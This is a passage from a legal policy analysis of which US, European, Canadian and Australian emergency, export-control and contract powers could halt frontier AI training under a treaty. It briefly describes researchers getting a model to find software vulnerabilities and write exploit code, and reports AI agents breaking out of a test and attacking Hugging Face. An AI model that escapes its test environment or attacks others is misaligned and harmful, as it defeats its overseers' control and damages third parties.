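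A stopgap spending law extended the Act by about ten weeks, from September 2026 to 11 December 2026. Section 2004 of the law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), makes no other change to the Act. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, and the president signed it on 2 September.

As of 3 December, Congress still had to pass another spending law to keep the government open, The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026) reports. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* described another stopgap as apparently inevitable, and the White House suggested it could run to 31 March. Such a law would be an obvious place to extend the DPA again, but Congress would have to include the extension.

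If the act's sunset date passes without an extension, the president would lose the power to issue Title I orders and to obtain information under section 705. Sections 707 and 708 are exempt from the sunset, so the protection for companies that obeyed earlier orders would continue, as would voluntary agreements.

Some members of Congress also want to limit how long a president can use the allocation power. H.R. 7688, a 2026 U.S. House bill, would cap control of a material's general distribution in the civilian market at one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. A June 2026 proposal to add DPA changes to the House's annual defence bill contains the same cap. If Congress adopted the cap, a halt that relied on allocating chips across the market could last at most about eighteen months.

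### The five tests

| Test | Allocation order | Reporting and inspection under section 705 | Voluntary agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies to domestic training | Doubtful | Yes, but cannot stop it | Yes, for companies that sign |
| Takes effect within days | Yes, unless Title I has lapsed or a court blocks it | Yes, unless the power has lapsed | Only if approved in advance |
| Binds owners of chips and data centres | Yes, if a court accepts the order | Yes, to report and admit officials | Only those that sign |
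| Permits inspection | Not by itself | Yes, by US officials | Yes, if the companies consent |
| Can last for years | Only if Congress keeps renewing Title I | Only if Congress keeps renewing the power | Yes, in terms of up to five years |

The inspection power in section 705 is wider than IEEPA's because it covers premises. However, the power is for administering and enforcing the Act, so a challenge to an allocation order could also weaken the inspections that depend on that order. Like IEEPA, section 705 has no procedure for admitting foreign inspectors within 24 hours. US officials would need the host government's permission to enter the data centre abroad.

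## Export controls and other partial powers in US law

In June 2026 the U.S. Commerce Department used export controls to take two of the world's most capable AI models offline within hours. Nobody had to declare an emergency or go to court first. This action is the closest American precedent for an order to halt AI, but it concerned access to finished models. Export law applies to things that leave the country or reach a foreigner, and a company can train a model without either happening.

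### How the Commerce Department took two models offline

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer, went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. According to David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused (cited in Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

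At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. From then on it needed a licence to export either model to any country or to give any foreign national access, including those in the United States and those it employed. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) puts the time to comply at roughly 90 minutes; the law firm represented a customer that later sued. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

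In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop all new releases of frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute. Anthropic later reported that in its own tests every model, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the exploit. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the government had evaluated the risks itself (S&P Global, 2026).

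The government never published the letter, and early commentators had to guess at its legal basis until, within days, Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) described a copy and Bloomberg published the text. Lutnick had cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that authorises interim controls on emerging technologies, and a regulation on exports that could end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries. He did not explain what evidence he had or which military uses worried him.

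Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign staff, and Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, work with officials on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke those promises or circumstances changed.

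Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, had sued on 23 June. It dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so no court decided whether the letter was lawful.

### Licences, letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act lets the Commerce Department require a licence to export civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the system through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS keeps a control list of more than 3,000 items. Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the intended use. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review licence applications.

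BIS can also tell a single company, by private letter, that a particular transaction now requires a licence. These "is informed" letters take effect at once, without the public comment period that a new regulation normally needs. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of a letter to Nvidia on 26 August 2022, which imposed a licence requirement on sales of certain AI chips to China and Russia. Kessler told Congress that these letters do not necessarily go through the interagency review that licence applications receive. They are attractive for a halt because one department can act the same day, with no emergency declaration, under a statute that has no sunset clause.

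Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of most recent citizenship or permanent residence. Citizens and lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons. The rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer executes.

Remote use of a model does not fit these definitions well. A customer who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on a server. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS told companies in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the cloud, without receiving its technology or source code, was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such use under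 export controls, a bill that would be largely unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

The government's best reply is that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model an enormous number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues against this by analogy to object code. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, with difficulty, but the deemed-export rule doesn't cover object code. Distillation is a similarly indirect way to obtain a technology, so the same reasoning should exempt a model's answers.

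The letter was also unusually broad. The military-intelligence provision it relied on concerns a defined group of countries, including China and Russia, but Lutnick applied it to every foreigner. The provision on emerging technologies first requires a "regular, ongoing interagency process" to identify them (GovInfo, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*). A bipartisan group of four House members asked whether the Commerce Department had followed the required interagency and public notice process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

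A company has fewer grounds than usual for challenging such a letter in court, because Congress exempted decisions under the act from the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally lets courts set aside arbitrary or badly reasoned agency action. The company has to show that the department exceeded its statutory authority or violated the Constitution. The argument about remote access is a claim of that kind, so the exemption might not have protected the June letter. It would matter more for a letter that clearly concerned an export but rested on weak evidence.

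### Could an export letter stop a training run?

An order to halt training must be able to stop American engineers from using American chips in an American building. Nothing in that activity leaves the country, and no foreigner receives anything. Lutnick's letter covered "transfer (in-country)" as well as exports, but the regulations define that phrase as a change in the use or user of an item within a *foreign* country. A wholly domestic training run therefore involves no transaction for which BIS could demand a licence.

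The developer in the running example has some foreign staff. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit for export controls, because they are the technology itself, and a control on them would apply to employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. BIS could write to the developer and require a licence before those employees see the weights or the training code. A developer that relied heavily on foreign engineers might have to pause while it reorganised.

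An export control that barred foreign nationals from working on a training run probably would not pause the run for long. The June letter stopped Americans from using Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners among its very large number of users. A developer knows the nationality of everyone on its training team, so it could revoke some people's access in an afternoon and let the rest continue working. A run already six weeks in may need relatively few people to continue. Rozenshtein also warns that such a control might exclude researchers whom the company needs to fix safety problems.

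The department has a much stronger case over the data centre abroad. The definition of an export includes any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", which covers sending partly trained weights to a foreign site. Export rules have no equivalent of IEEPA's exception for informational materials. They generally exclude published information, but a developer's secret weights are not published. The developer might still invoke a separate exemption for certain transfers with end-to-end encryption, so officials would need to establish how it moves and uses the weights.

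If the two data centres exchange weights throughout the run, a letter could stop the exchange on the day of activation. The American half might then continue alone. Assuming an even split, it would have 50,000 H100-equivalents and perform about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. At that speed, it would take less than six hours to do another 10²⁴ FLOP of training, which is the draft treaty's allowance for a new model.

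One part of the export regulations governs conduct instead of items. Americans need a licence before they "support" certain weapons programmes, the military intelligence services of certain countries, or the production of advanced chips in China. The regulations define support to include almost any service or employment that the person knows may help, and BIS can impose the requirement by letter. This rule comes closer to what a halt needs, because an engineer's work can count as support even if no technology moves, but the work must contribute to one of the listed activities. Officials could use the rule against an American cloud company that trains a model for a foreign military. They would struggle to apply it to a domestic commercial model on the grounds that spies might one day steal the model, since a natural response to that danger is better security.

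Officials could also use the threat of an export letter as leverage. According to S&P Global, Kessler testified that developers had learned that BIS can restrict a model's spread when its maker does not cooperate before release. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the resulting arrangement licensing in all but name. A developer that expects to earn much of its revenue abroad might stop a training run if it believed it would never get permission to sell the model there.

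That kind of pressure is a poor substitute for a legal prohibition. A developer with enough American customers, or one that wants the model mainly for its own research, could ignore it. Other governments could not easily rely on it, because private letters and undisclosed promises can change without their knowledge. It would also contradict the administration's stated policy, since President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 disclaims any mandatory licensing requirement for the "development" of new models, as Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop*. A president can revoke an executive order, but until he does, a developer would cite that disclaimer in court.

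### Powers over supply chains, communications, electricity and contracts

Several other laws give officials power over something a training run needs.

| Power | What officials can do | Why it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain rules for information technology (Executive Order 13873) | Block dealings in technology linked to foreign adversaries | The rules rest on IEEPA and protect Americans from foreign products, so a run without such products is outside them |
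| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Close radio stations and certain electronic devices in a national emergency | The devices must be suitable as navigational aids, which data centres are not in any ordinary sense |
| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | Order temporary generation, delivery and transmission of electricity in an emergency | The purpose is to keep the grid supplied, not to control what customers do with power |
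| Texas Senate Bill 6 (2025) | Cut off large new electricity users during a grid emergency | The power ends when the shortage does, and applies only in Texas |
| Federal contract conditions | Require contractors to follow AI rules | A company can refuse federal work, and new conditions take time to reach existing contracts |

Section 706 (section 606 in the U.S. Code) would be the most drastic of these powers if a court read it broadly enough to cover AI. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the statute's reference to devices "capable of emitting electromagnetic radiations" could arguably include most of the computers in a data centre. But the same sentence limits the power to devices suitable for navigation beyond five miles. Congress worried in 1951 that enemy aircraft might follow American radio signals to their targets. A separate subsection lets the president close facilities for wire communication,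 but only during a state or threat of war. Neither power is obviously useful for carrying out a peacetime agreement with China.

Texas's law on disconnecting large electricity users may not be enough to stop an AI data centre, although cutting the power looks simpler than other methods. The law covers users of 75 megawatts or more. A data centre with 50,000 H100s might draw around 70 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts per chip including the rest of the server and cooling, so the American half of the run could fall just below the threshold. A larger site could be disconnected only when the grid was short of power, and it might have its own generators. Cutting the power would also cut off service to every other customer of the data centre, including hospitals or banks using existing models that the halt would still allow.

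However, grid operators need equipment that can disconnect a large customer quickly. If Congress or a state banned AI training above a threshold, the same equipment could help officials enforce the ban against a customer that refused to comply.

Contract conditions are slower but may be the most useful item in the table. Courts generally let a president add conditions to federal contracts if the conditions have a reasonably close connection to economical and efficient procurement. The Institute expects safety conditions on AI contracts would meet this test. It also suggests that the government could forbid its contractors from dealing with companies that break the conditions, a step it calls novel and aggressive but probably lawful.

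Conditions in federal contracts are better aimed at the large cloud companies than at the developers. The Pentagon stopped working with Anthropic earlier in 2026, and the company still released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A cloud company with many federal customers has more to lose. If its contracts required it to refuse any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, the condition would also restrict developers who have never sold anything to the government. A court might be more sceptical of this condition than of one placed on developers, because banning other customers' training has little to do with buying computing services economically.

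### Stopping the run in the example

None of the powers in the table would stop the example run on the day of activation, and an export letter would stop only part of it. The most plausible combination under existing law adds the Defense Production Act:

1. BIS writes to the developer and the cloud company, requiring a licence to send weights, checkpoints or training code to the data centre abroad, or to release them to foreign staff. It refuses to grant one.
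2. The government places a priority order under the DPA for all the computing time on the American chips. At the earlier assumed price of $2 per chip per hour, this costs about $2.4 million a day for 50,000 chips.
3. As the cloud company's federal contracts come up for renewal, officials add a clause that bars it from hosting training above the limit.

If both companies obeyed, the first two steps would end the run that day. The export letter is more secure than the priority order because it concerns a real export. The priority order depends on a genuine government use for the computing time and on Congress keeping Title I of the DPA in force. If a judge suspended the order, the American half of the run could resume while the export letter remained in effect. The contract clause might last for years, but it would probably come too late for this run.

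The developer would still have a model trained with about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It could lawfully move its latest checkpoint to another American cloud company and continue training there with staff who are citizens or permanent residents. Officials would have to find the new provider and buy its capacity too. The original cloud company could lease the idle chips abroad to a foreign developer that brought its own code and weights, unless the host government intervened or a condition in the chips' export licence prevented it. The developer could also continue research into more efficient training methods, as long as it kept the controlled technology away from foreigners.

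A developer that owned its data centre, trained only in the United States and employed no foreign staff would escape this combination. It would make no foreign transfers for BIS to license and might sell no computing time for the government to buy. To stop it, the president would need a court to accept an allocation order under the DPA, or Congress to pass a new law.

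## Emergency and intervention powers in Europe, Canada and Australia

The developer in the running example trains half its model in a data centre abroad. An American order can bar the cloud company from serving the developer there, but only the host government can send officials into the building or stop a local company from leasing the idle chips. The host government would also have to stop its own developers.

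A halt treaty would probably not give a government the domestic power to carry out a halt. In Britain, Canada and Australia, a treaty does not change domestic law until the legislature acts. The Dutch constitution gives direct effect to treaty provisions that bind everyone, and European Union courts can apply some clauses of agreements the EU has joined. But the draft treaty's promise to "ban and prohibit" training binds only governments. Officials would have to rely on existing statutes, which legislators wrote for floods, shortages, riots and cyberattacks.

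### The United Kingdom's Civil Contingencies Act

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the British government make emergency regulations, which are in effect temporary laws. The Act defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. Damage to human welfare means any of eight listed harms, including loss of life, damage to property and disruption of energy supplies or communications. The situation only has to be one that "may cause" such a harm, and it can arise outside the country.

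Ministers must be satisfied of three things before they make regulations:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur.
2. New provision is necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it.
3. The need is urgent.

Regulations can then do anything an act of Parliament could do, within a few limits. They can prohibit specified activities, requisition or confiscate property with or without compensation, override other statutes and give any named person the power to issue orders. Ministers could therefore use one set of regulations to ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, order a data centre to switch off its chips and admit foreign inspectors, a wider range of measures than any of the American powers covers.

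The penalties are light, at most three months in prison and a fine that only a magistrates' court can impose. A developer might risk those penalties, but officials could take control of the building instead. Ministers must also declare that the regulations are proportionate and compatible with human rights. A court can strike down the regulations if they are not, which it cannot do to an act of Parliament.

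Whether a halt meets the first condition depends on why the states activated it. If a laboratory had just found that its model could help someone make a biological weapon, ministers could call continued training a situation that may cause loss of life. If the treaty only set a start date, they would have more trouble naming an emergency, because the duty to honour a treaty isn't one of the listed harms. They could still argue that training itself is the dangerous situation, but it would have gone on for years without their calling it an emergency.

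The Act is poorly suited to a long halt because its regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if both Houses of Parliament do not approve them within seven days of ministers laying them. Ministers may make new regulations when the old ones lapse, but a ten-year halt would need about 122 sets, each approved by both Houses. The legal case also gets weaker with each renewal. In the first month, ministers can say they had no time to pass an ordinary law, but by the twentieth they would have no good answer if a developer asked a court why the need was still urgent.

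Governments have avoided using the Act even in a crisis that plainly qualified. In March 2020 ministers dealt with the coronavirus through public health law and a new statute, the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed six days after its introduction. This suggests that in a halt, ministers could reasonably make emergency regulations on the day of activation and use the following month to get a permanent act through Parliament. A proposed amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down would suit a halt more directly. An older law already lets ministers carry out some UN Security Council decisions by order.

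### What the European Commission can order under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The European Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of models already on the market then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including with fines, since 2 August 2026, according to its *General FAQ*.

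Under *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check whether its provider is complying if documents have not settled the question. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, of 20 July 2026, specifies that this access can include the model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it, and can match whatever access the provider gives its own employees. The Commission can also require the provider to turn off logging so that the provider cannot see what the evaluators are testing.

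*Article 93* covers what happens next. The Commission may "request" that a provider:

- comply with its duties;
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it;
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

The "request" is effectively an order, because a provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the provider offers its own commitments to reduce the risk, the Commission can make them binding.

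In urgent cases the Commission can also order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. This is the closest equivalent in EU law to the American export letter of June 2026. Its legal basis looks vulnerable because the power appears in the implementing regulation, and the articles it cites authorise the Commission to arrange evaluations and set procedures for fines. A provider could argue that a power to block a product must be in the AI Act itself.

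### Does the Act apply before a model reaches the market?

A halt has to stop training, but much of the Act's text suggests that the Act does not cover training. Article 2(8) excludes "research, testing or development activity" on a model before anyone places it on the market or puts it into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. One of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law) states that providers' obligations apply once the model is on the market.

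The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) nevertheless cover training. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large pre-training run, and providers of models with systemic risk must reduce that risk throughout the lifecycle. They must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the run starts, because they have to book the computing power in advance. The run in the example would have passed the threshold after about 28 hours, so a developer that intends to sell the model in Europe should have notified the Commission well before the six-week point.

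The two sets of rules can be reconciled. A provider that brings a model to the EU market must have managed its risks from the beginning, so the Commission can punish it afterwards for careless training. A company that never brings the model to the EU market has no such duty. On this reading, the Commission can keep the finished model off the EU market but can't stop the training run. The guidelines bind only the Commission, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

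However, a company may use a model before selling it. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, examines AI that a company uses only in-house. The analysis starts from the recital that ties providers' obligations to placing a model on the market. Under that recital, a model also counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and puts that system into service. The Act defines "putting into service" to include supply "for own use" in the EU. A developer whose European staff use an unreleased model to write training code might therefore already come under the Act.

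Article 2(6) exempts only models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. The developer would probably claim that its work is research, but Pistillo argues that research aimed at better products falls outside the exemption. He borrows the distinction from EU chemicals law, which treats small laboratory experiments more leniently than work to develop a product. By that standard, a small model that researchers train to study deception could be exempt, but a model that helps build its own successor would not be. He calls the question open, including whether pre-training counts as exempt "development".

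His argument is plausible but of limited use for a halt. It covers only a developer that already uses the half-trained model, so a developer could avoid it by waiting to use the model. Even if the Act applied, the Commission could act only on an infringement or a serious systemic risk, and a treaty obligation is neither.

The Act gives stronger authority over further training of models already on sale. The Commission counts all later development by the same provider as part of the original model's lifecycle. To reduce systemic risk, it could request after an evaluation that the provider stop fine-tuning a released model. MIRI's draft treaty also restricts such training. For a new pre-training run, the Act provides little beyond early notice. Its "stop" button requirement, which Perez discusses, applies to high-risk systems in use, not to training runs.

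### Article 122 and the powers of member states

Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union has more potential. It lets the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, adopt "measures appropriate to the economic situation", in particular when there are severe difficulties in the supply of certain products. The Commission proposes the measure and the Council decides by qualified majority, so one or two governments cannot block it. The European Parliament has no vote.

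The Council has read those words broadly. In 2022 it capped the revenue that many electricity producers could keep during the energy crisis. In December 2025 it prohibited the return of about €210 billion of Russian central bank assets held in the EU, reasoning that returning them would cause serious economic harm. The second measure is a useful precedent for a halt because it restricts what private companies can do with property they hold and doesn't need a six-month renewal that one government could veto. The Council also adopted it only nine days after the Commission proposed it.

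A regulation under Article 122 could bind developers, cloud companies and data-centre owners in all 27 member states on the same day. The Council would need to justify it on economic grounds, perhaps by arguing that an uncontrollable AI system would do more economic damage than an energy shortage. Judges might find that speculative, and they might also think Article 122 is meant for temporary difficulties, not a technology policy that could last decades. The Parliament would also have reason to object. In 2025 it sued the Council for using Article 122 to set up a €150 billion defence loan scheme without Parliament's involvement. But a lawsuit in the EU courts suspends a measure only if the judges order it, so a halt would probably stay in force while they decided.

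A response that takes nine days is too slow to be the only one. If the European data centre in the example kept its 50,000 H100-equivalents running, it would do almost 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training in that time, about 40 times the draft treaty's limit. The Commission would have to prepare the regulation before activation.

The EU's newer emergency law, the Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act, is less useful. It has applied since May 2026 and was a response to the border closures and shortages of the pandemic, so its purpose is to keep goods, services and workers moving between member states. The Council can activate an emergency mode for up to six months and extend it. While the mode is active, the Commission can ask companies for information and ask them to prioritize orders for goods needed in the crisis. The law does not let the Commission forbid a company to do something dangerous,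 and it excludes semiconductors.

That leaves much to national governments, which keep responsibility for national security under the EU treaties. They also have police and inspectors, while the AI Act's provisions on evaluating models do not mention searching a building. Some governments already have emergency laws in place. Germany's constitution, for example, allows certain defence laws to be applied only after a vote or an alliance decision.

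A developer might argue that a national ban on training conflicts with EU law. The AI Act's first recital describes the Act as preventing member states from restricting the "development, marketing and use" of AI systems unless the Act allows it. The government would reply that a recital cannot override Article 2(8), which excludes development before a model reaches the market from the Act's scope. It is hard to see how the Act forbids national rules on activity it does not cover. That reply is probably right, but a developer could use the dispute to delay the ban.

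### The Netherlands and Nexperia

In 2025 the Dutch government used a dormant emergency law on Nexperia, a chipmaker based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes basic chips for cars and consumer electronics. According to the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act Wbg 6th of November 2025* (2025), officials believed that its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was improperly moving assets, money, technology and knowledge to a foreign entity.

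On 30 September the economic affairs minister, Vincent Karremans, invoked the Goods Availability Act. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), no minister had used it since it came into force in 1952. His order barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, business activities or personnel for one year. The minister could block or reverse company decisions, but ordinary production continued. He did not announce the order until 12 October.

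The Dutch Minister of Economic Affairs aimed to prevent Nexperia's products from becoming unavailable in a future emergency, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). He did not claim that an emergency had begun. *Government intervention*, by the law firm Loyens & Loeff, describes the risk he identified as a threat to national economic security, with particular consequences for the car, electronics and defence industries.

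The Enterprise Chamber, an Amsterdam court that hears disputes about how companies are run, acted at the same time. It suspended Zhang and temporarily transferred the voting rights of 99 of the holding company's 100 shares to an independent party, according to All About Industries' *Netherlands orders oversight of Nexperia*. The suspension removed the man who the government thought was trying to make the changes that its order blocked.

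China retaliated by blocking exports of the chips that Nexperia finishes there, and carmakers warned that they would have to stop production. On 19 November, after talks with Beijing, Karremans suspended the order. He called China's steps to restore the supply of chips "a show of goodwill" (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act 19 November 2025*, 2025). The order had lasted 50 days, and the court's measures remained in place after it was suspended.

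The Dutch Act is an encouraging precedent for a halt because it worked on the day a minister signed an order, after 73 years unused. It could be applied to a modern chip company because it covers "goods" in general. But the Act exists to keep goods available, which causes the same difficulty as the American Defense Production Act. A Dutch minister could probably forbid a data centre to sell its chips or ship them abroad. Forbidding it to use them for training would be harder to justify, unless the government wanted to reserve the chips for another use. The power is therefore better suited to the draft treaty's chip inventory than to its training ban.

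The order ended more because of outside pressure than because of its wording. The Netherlands acted alone against a company that did most of its finishing work in China, and it came under pressure to back down within weeks. If China were a party to the halt, it would have less reason to retaliate against an order carrying out the halt. A government outside the agreement could respond much as China did.

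### Canada's Emergencies Act

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 replaced the War Measures Act, which governments had used to intern people of Japanese descent and to arrest hundreds of people in Quebec in 1970. Its drafters wanted to make emergency powers harder to abuse. The cabinet can declare a national emergency only for an urgent, critical and temporary situation that no other Canadian law can deal with effectively. The situation must either seriously endanger Canadians and exceed what a province can handle, or seriously threaten the country's sovereignty, security or territorial integrity. It must also fit one of four categories, each with its own powers.

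| Category | What must be happening | First period | Power most useful for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public welfare | A natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution | 90 days | Requisition of property |
| Public order | A threat to Canada's security, as defined in the law on its intelligence service | 30 days | Prohibiting the use of specified property |
| International | Intimidation, coercion or serious force involving Canada and another country | 60 days | Controlling an industry and its equipment, and searching premises |
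| War | Real or imminent armed conflict involving Canada or an ally | 120 days | Almost any order needed to deal with the emergency |

The powers that would be most useful for a halt have the conditions it is least likely to meet. In an international emergency, the cabinet could control the whole AI industry and send in investigators, but the emergency must arise from acts such as coercion, and an agreement between states to stop training is close to the opposite. A public order declaration would let the cabinet forbid the use of a data centre, but it requires a threat to security, defined as espionage, sabotage, certain foreign-influenced activities, serious political violence or attempts to overthrow the government. A company training a model is doing none of these things, even if its model is a target for espionage. A runaway AI system might count as an "accident", but an accident that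 has not yet happened would have to be imminent.

The government has used the Act once, on 14 February 2022, when it declared a public order emergency after truck drivers protesting against pandemic rules blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. It banned certain gatherings and had banks freeze protesters' accounts, then revoked the declaration nine days later. A public inquiry under Justice Paul Rouleau concluded in 2023, with some reluctance, that the cabinet had met the legal threshold.

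In January 2024 Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the Canadian government had not met the legal requirements for invoking the Emergencies Act. He found that police could have dealt with most of the protests under ordinary law, and that the government lacked reasonable grounds to believe there was a threat of serious violence, as the Act requires. The blockades did cause economic harm, but he did not accept that as a substitute for such a threat. He also held that the measures had violated the protesters' freedom of expression and their protection against unreasonable search. The Federal Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal in January 2026.

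Part of that reasoning would help a government that wanted to halt AI training, because Canada has no ordinary law that lets an official stop a training run, whereas the police in 2022 had other powers. The rest would hurt it, because Mosley held the cabinet to the definition of the category it had chosen. A judge who did the same would not let the cabinet treat general fears about AI as a threat of violence. Mosley's decision came almost two years after the events, so a weak declaration might still stop a run. But the government would be relying on a power it probably did not have, and the other parties to the treaty would know that the next declaration might fail sooner.

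The Act also entitles people to reasonable compensation for losses that emergency measures cause, so a developer could claim compensation for wasted computing time. Parliament can extend a declaration, but the Act defines a national emergency as being "of a temporary nature", which does not fit a halt that states expect to last for decades.

### Australia's power to direct infrastructure operators

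Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act of 2018 is the only law in this section that expressly names data storage and processing as a sector. Amendments in 2021 let the home affairs minister authorise directions to companies in the Act's sectors after a serious cyber incident. In 2024 Parliament extended the power to other kinds of incident, including physical ones. With the minister's authorisation, officials can demand information or order an operator to take an action or refrain from one. An operator that disobeys an order to act can face up to two years in prison.

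The minister must be satisfied that an incident has happened, is happening or is imminent, that it affects critical infrastructure, and that it seriously threatens Australia's stability, defence or national security. There must be no other regulatory system that offers a practical and effective response, and the operator must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident. An authorisation lasts up to 20 days, though the minister can issue another.

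A planned training run that is going well is not an incident. It would become one if the model did what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, when they broke out of a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. If those agents had been running in an Australian data centre and had attacked a hospital or a bank, officials could have ordered the operator to cut the agents off, but could not have stopped the data centre from training other models for the next ten years.

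An older provision of the same law looks better suited to a halt because it does not depend on an incident. The minister can direct an operator to do or refrain from doing something if there is a risk to security, which here means espionage, sabotage, foreign interference and similar threats. But the minister must first try to negotiate in good faith and must have an adverse assessment from ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency. ASIO could more easily write such an assessment about a data centre with a suspicious foreign owner than about an Australian laboratory planning ambitious research.

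The sector also covers less than its name suggests. A data centre counts as critical mainly because it serves governments or holds important data for other critical infrastructure. One that only trains AI models may not qualify, although such sites matter most for a halt. Officials can still direct such a site during an incident, but only if the incident affects an asset that does qualify.

### The five tests

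| Power | Applies to domestic training | Takes effect within days | Binds owners of chips and data centres | Permits inspection | Can last for years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK: Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, if ministers can show an emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes, including foreign inspectors if the regulations provide for them | No, 30 days at a time |
| EU: AI Act, Articles 92 and 93 | Probably only further training of models already on the market | Possibly, through interim measures | No, only model providers | Access to models and hosting infrastructure, but no express power to search premises | Yes |
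| EU: Article 122 | Plausible but untested | Only with a text ready in advance | Yes | Yes, if the regulation provides for it | Probably |
| Netherlands: Goods Availability Act | Doubtful, but can probably keep chips in place | Yes | Yes | Untested | Uncertain, as the Nexperia order had a one-year limit |
| Canada: Emergencies Act | Doubtful, because no category fits well | Yes | Yes, if a suitable category applies | Express search power in an international emergency | No, 30 to 120 days at a time for a temporary situation |
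| Australia: incident directions | Only in response to an incident | Yes | Yes, for sites the law covers | Information, but no standing access for foreign inspectors | No, 20 days at a time |

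## Powers to stop AI training in China, East Asia and the Gulf

MIRI's draft treaty makes China one of the two governments on its Executive Council. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, partly with Japanese machines and materials, and South Korea makes much of the memory used with them. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building some of the largest data centres outside the United States and China. A halt would require a government order in most of these places. In several of them the government could stop a company within hours, but outsiders might never see the order.

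### China's emergency law

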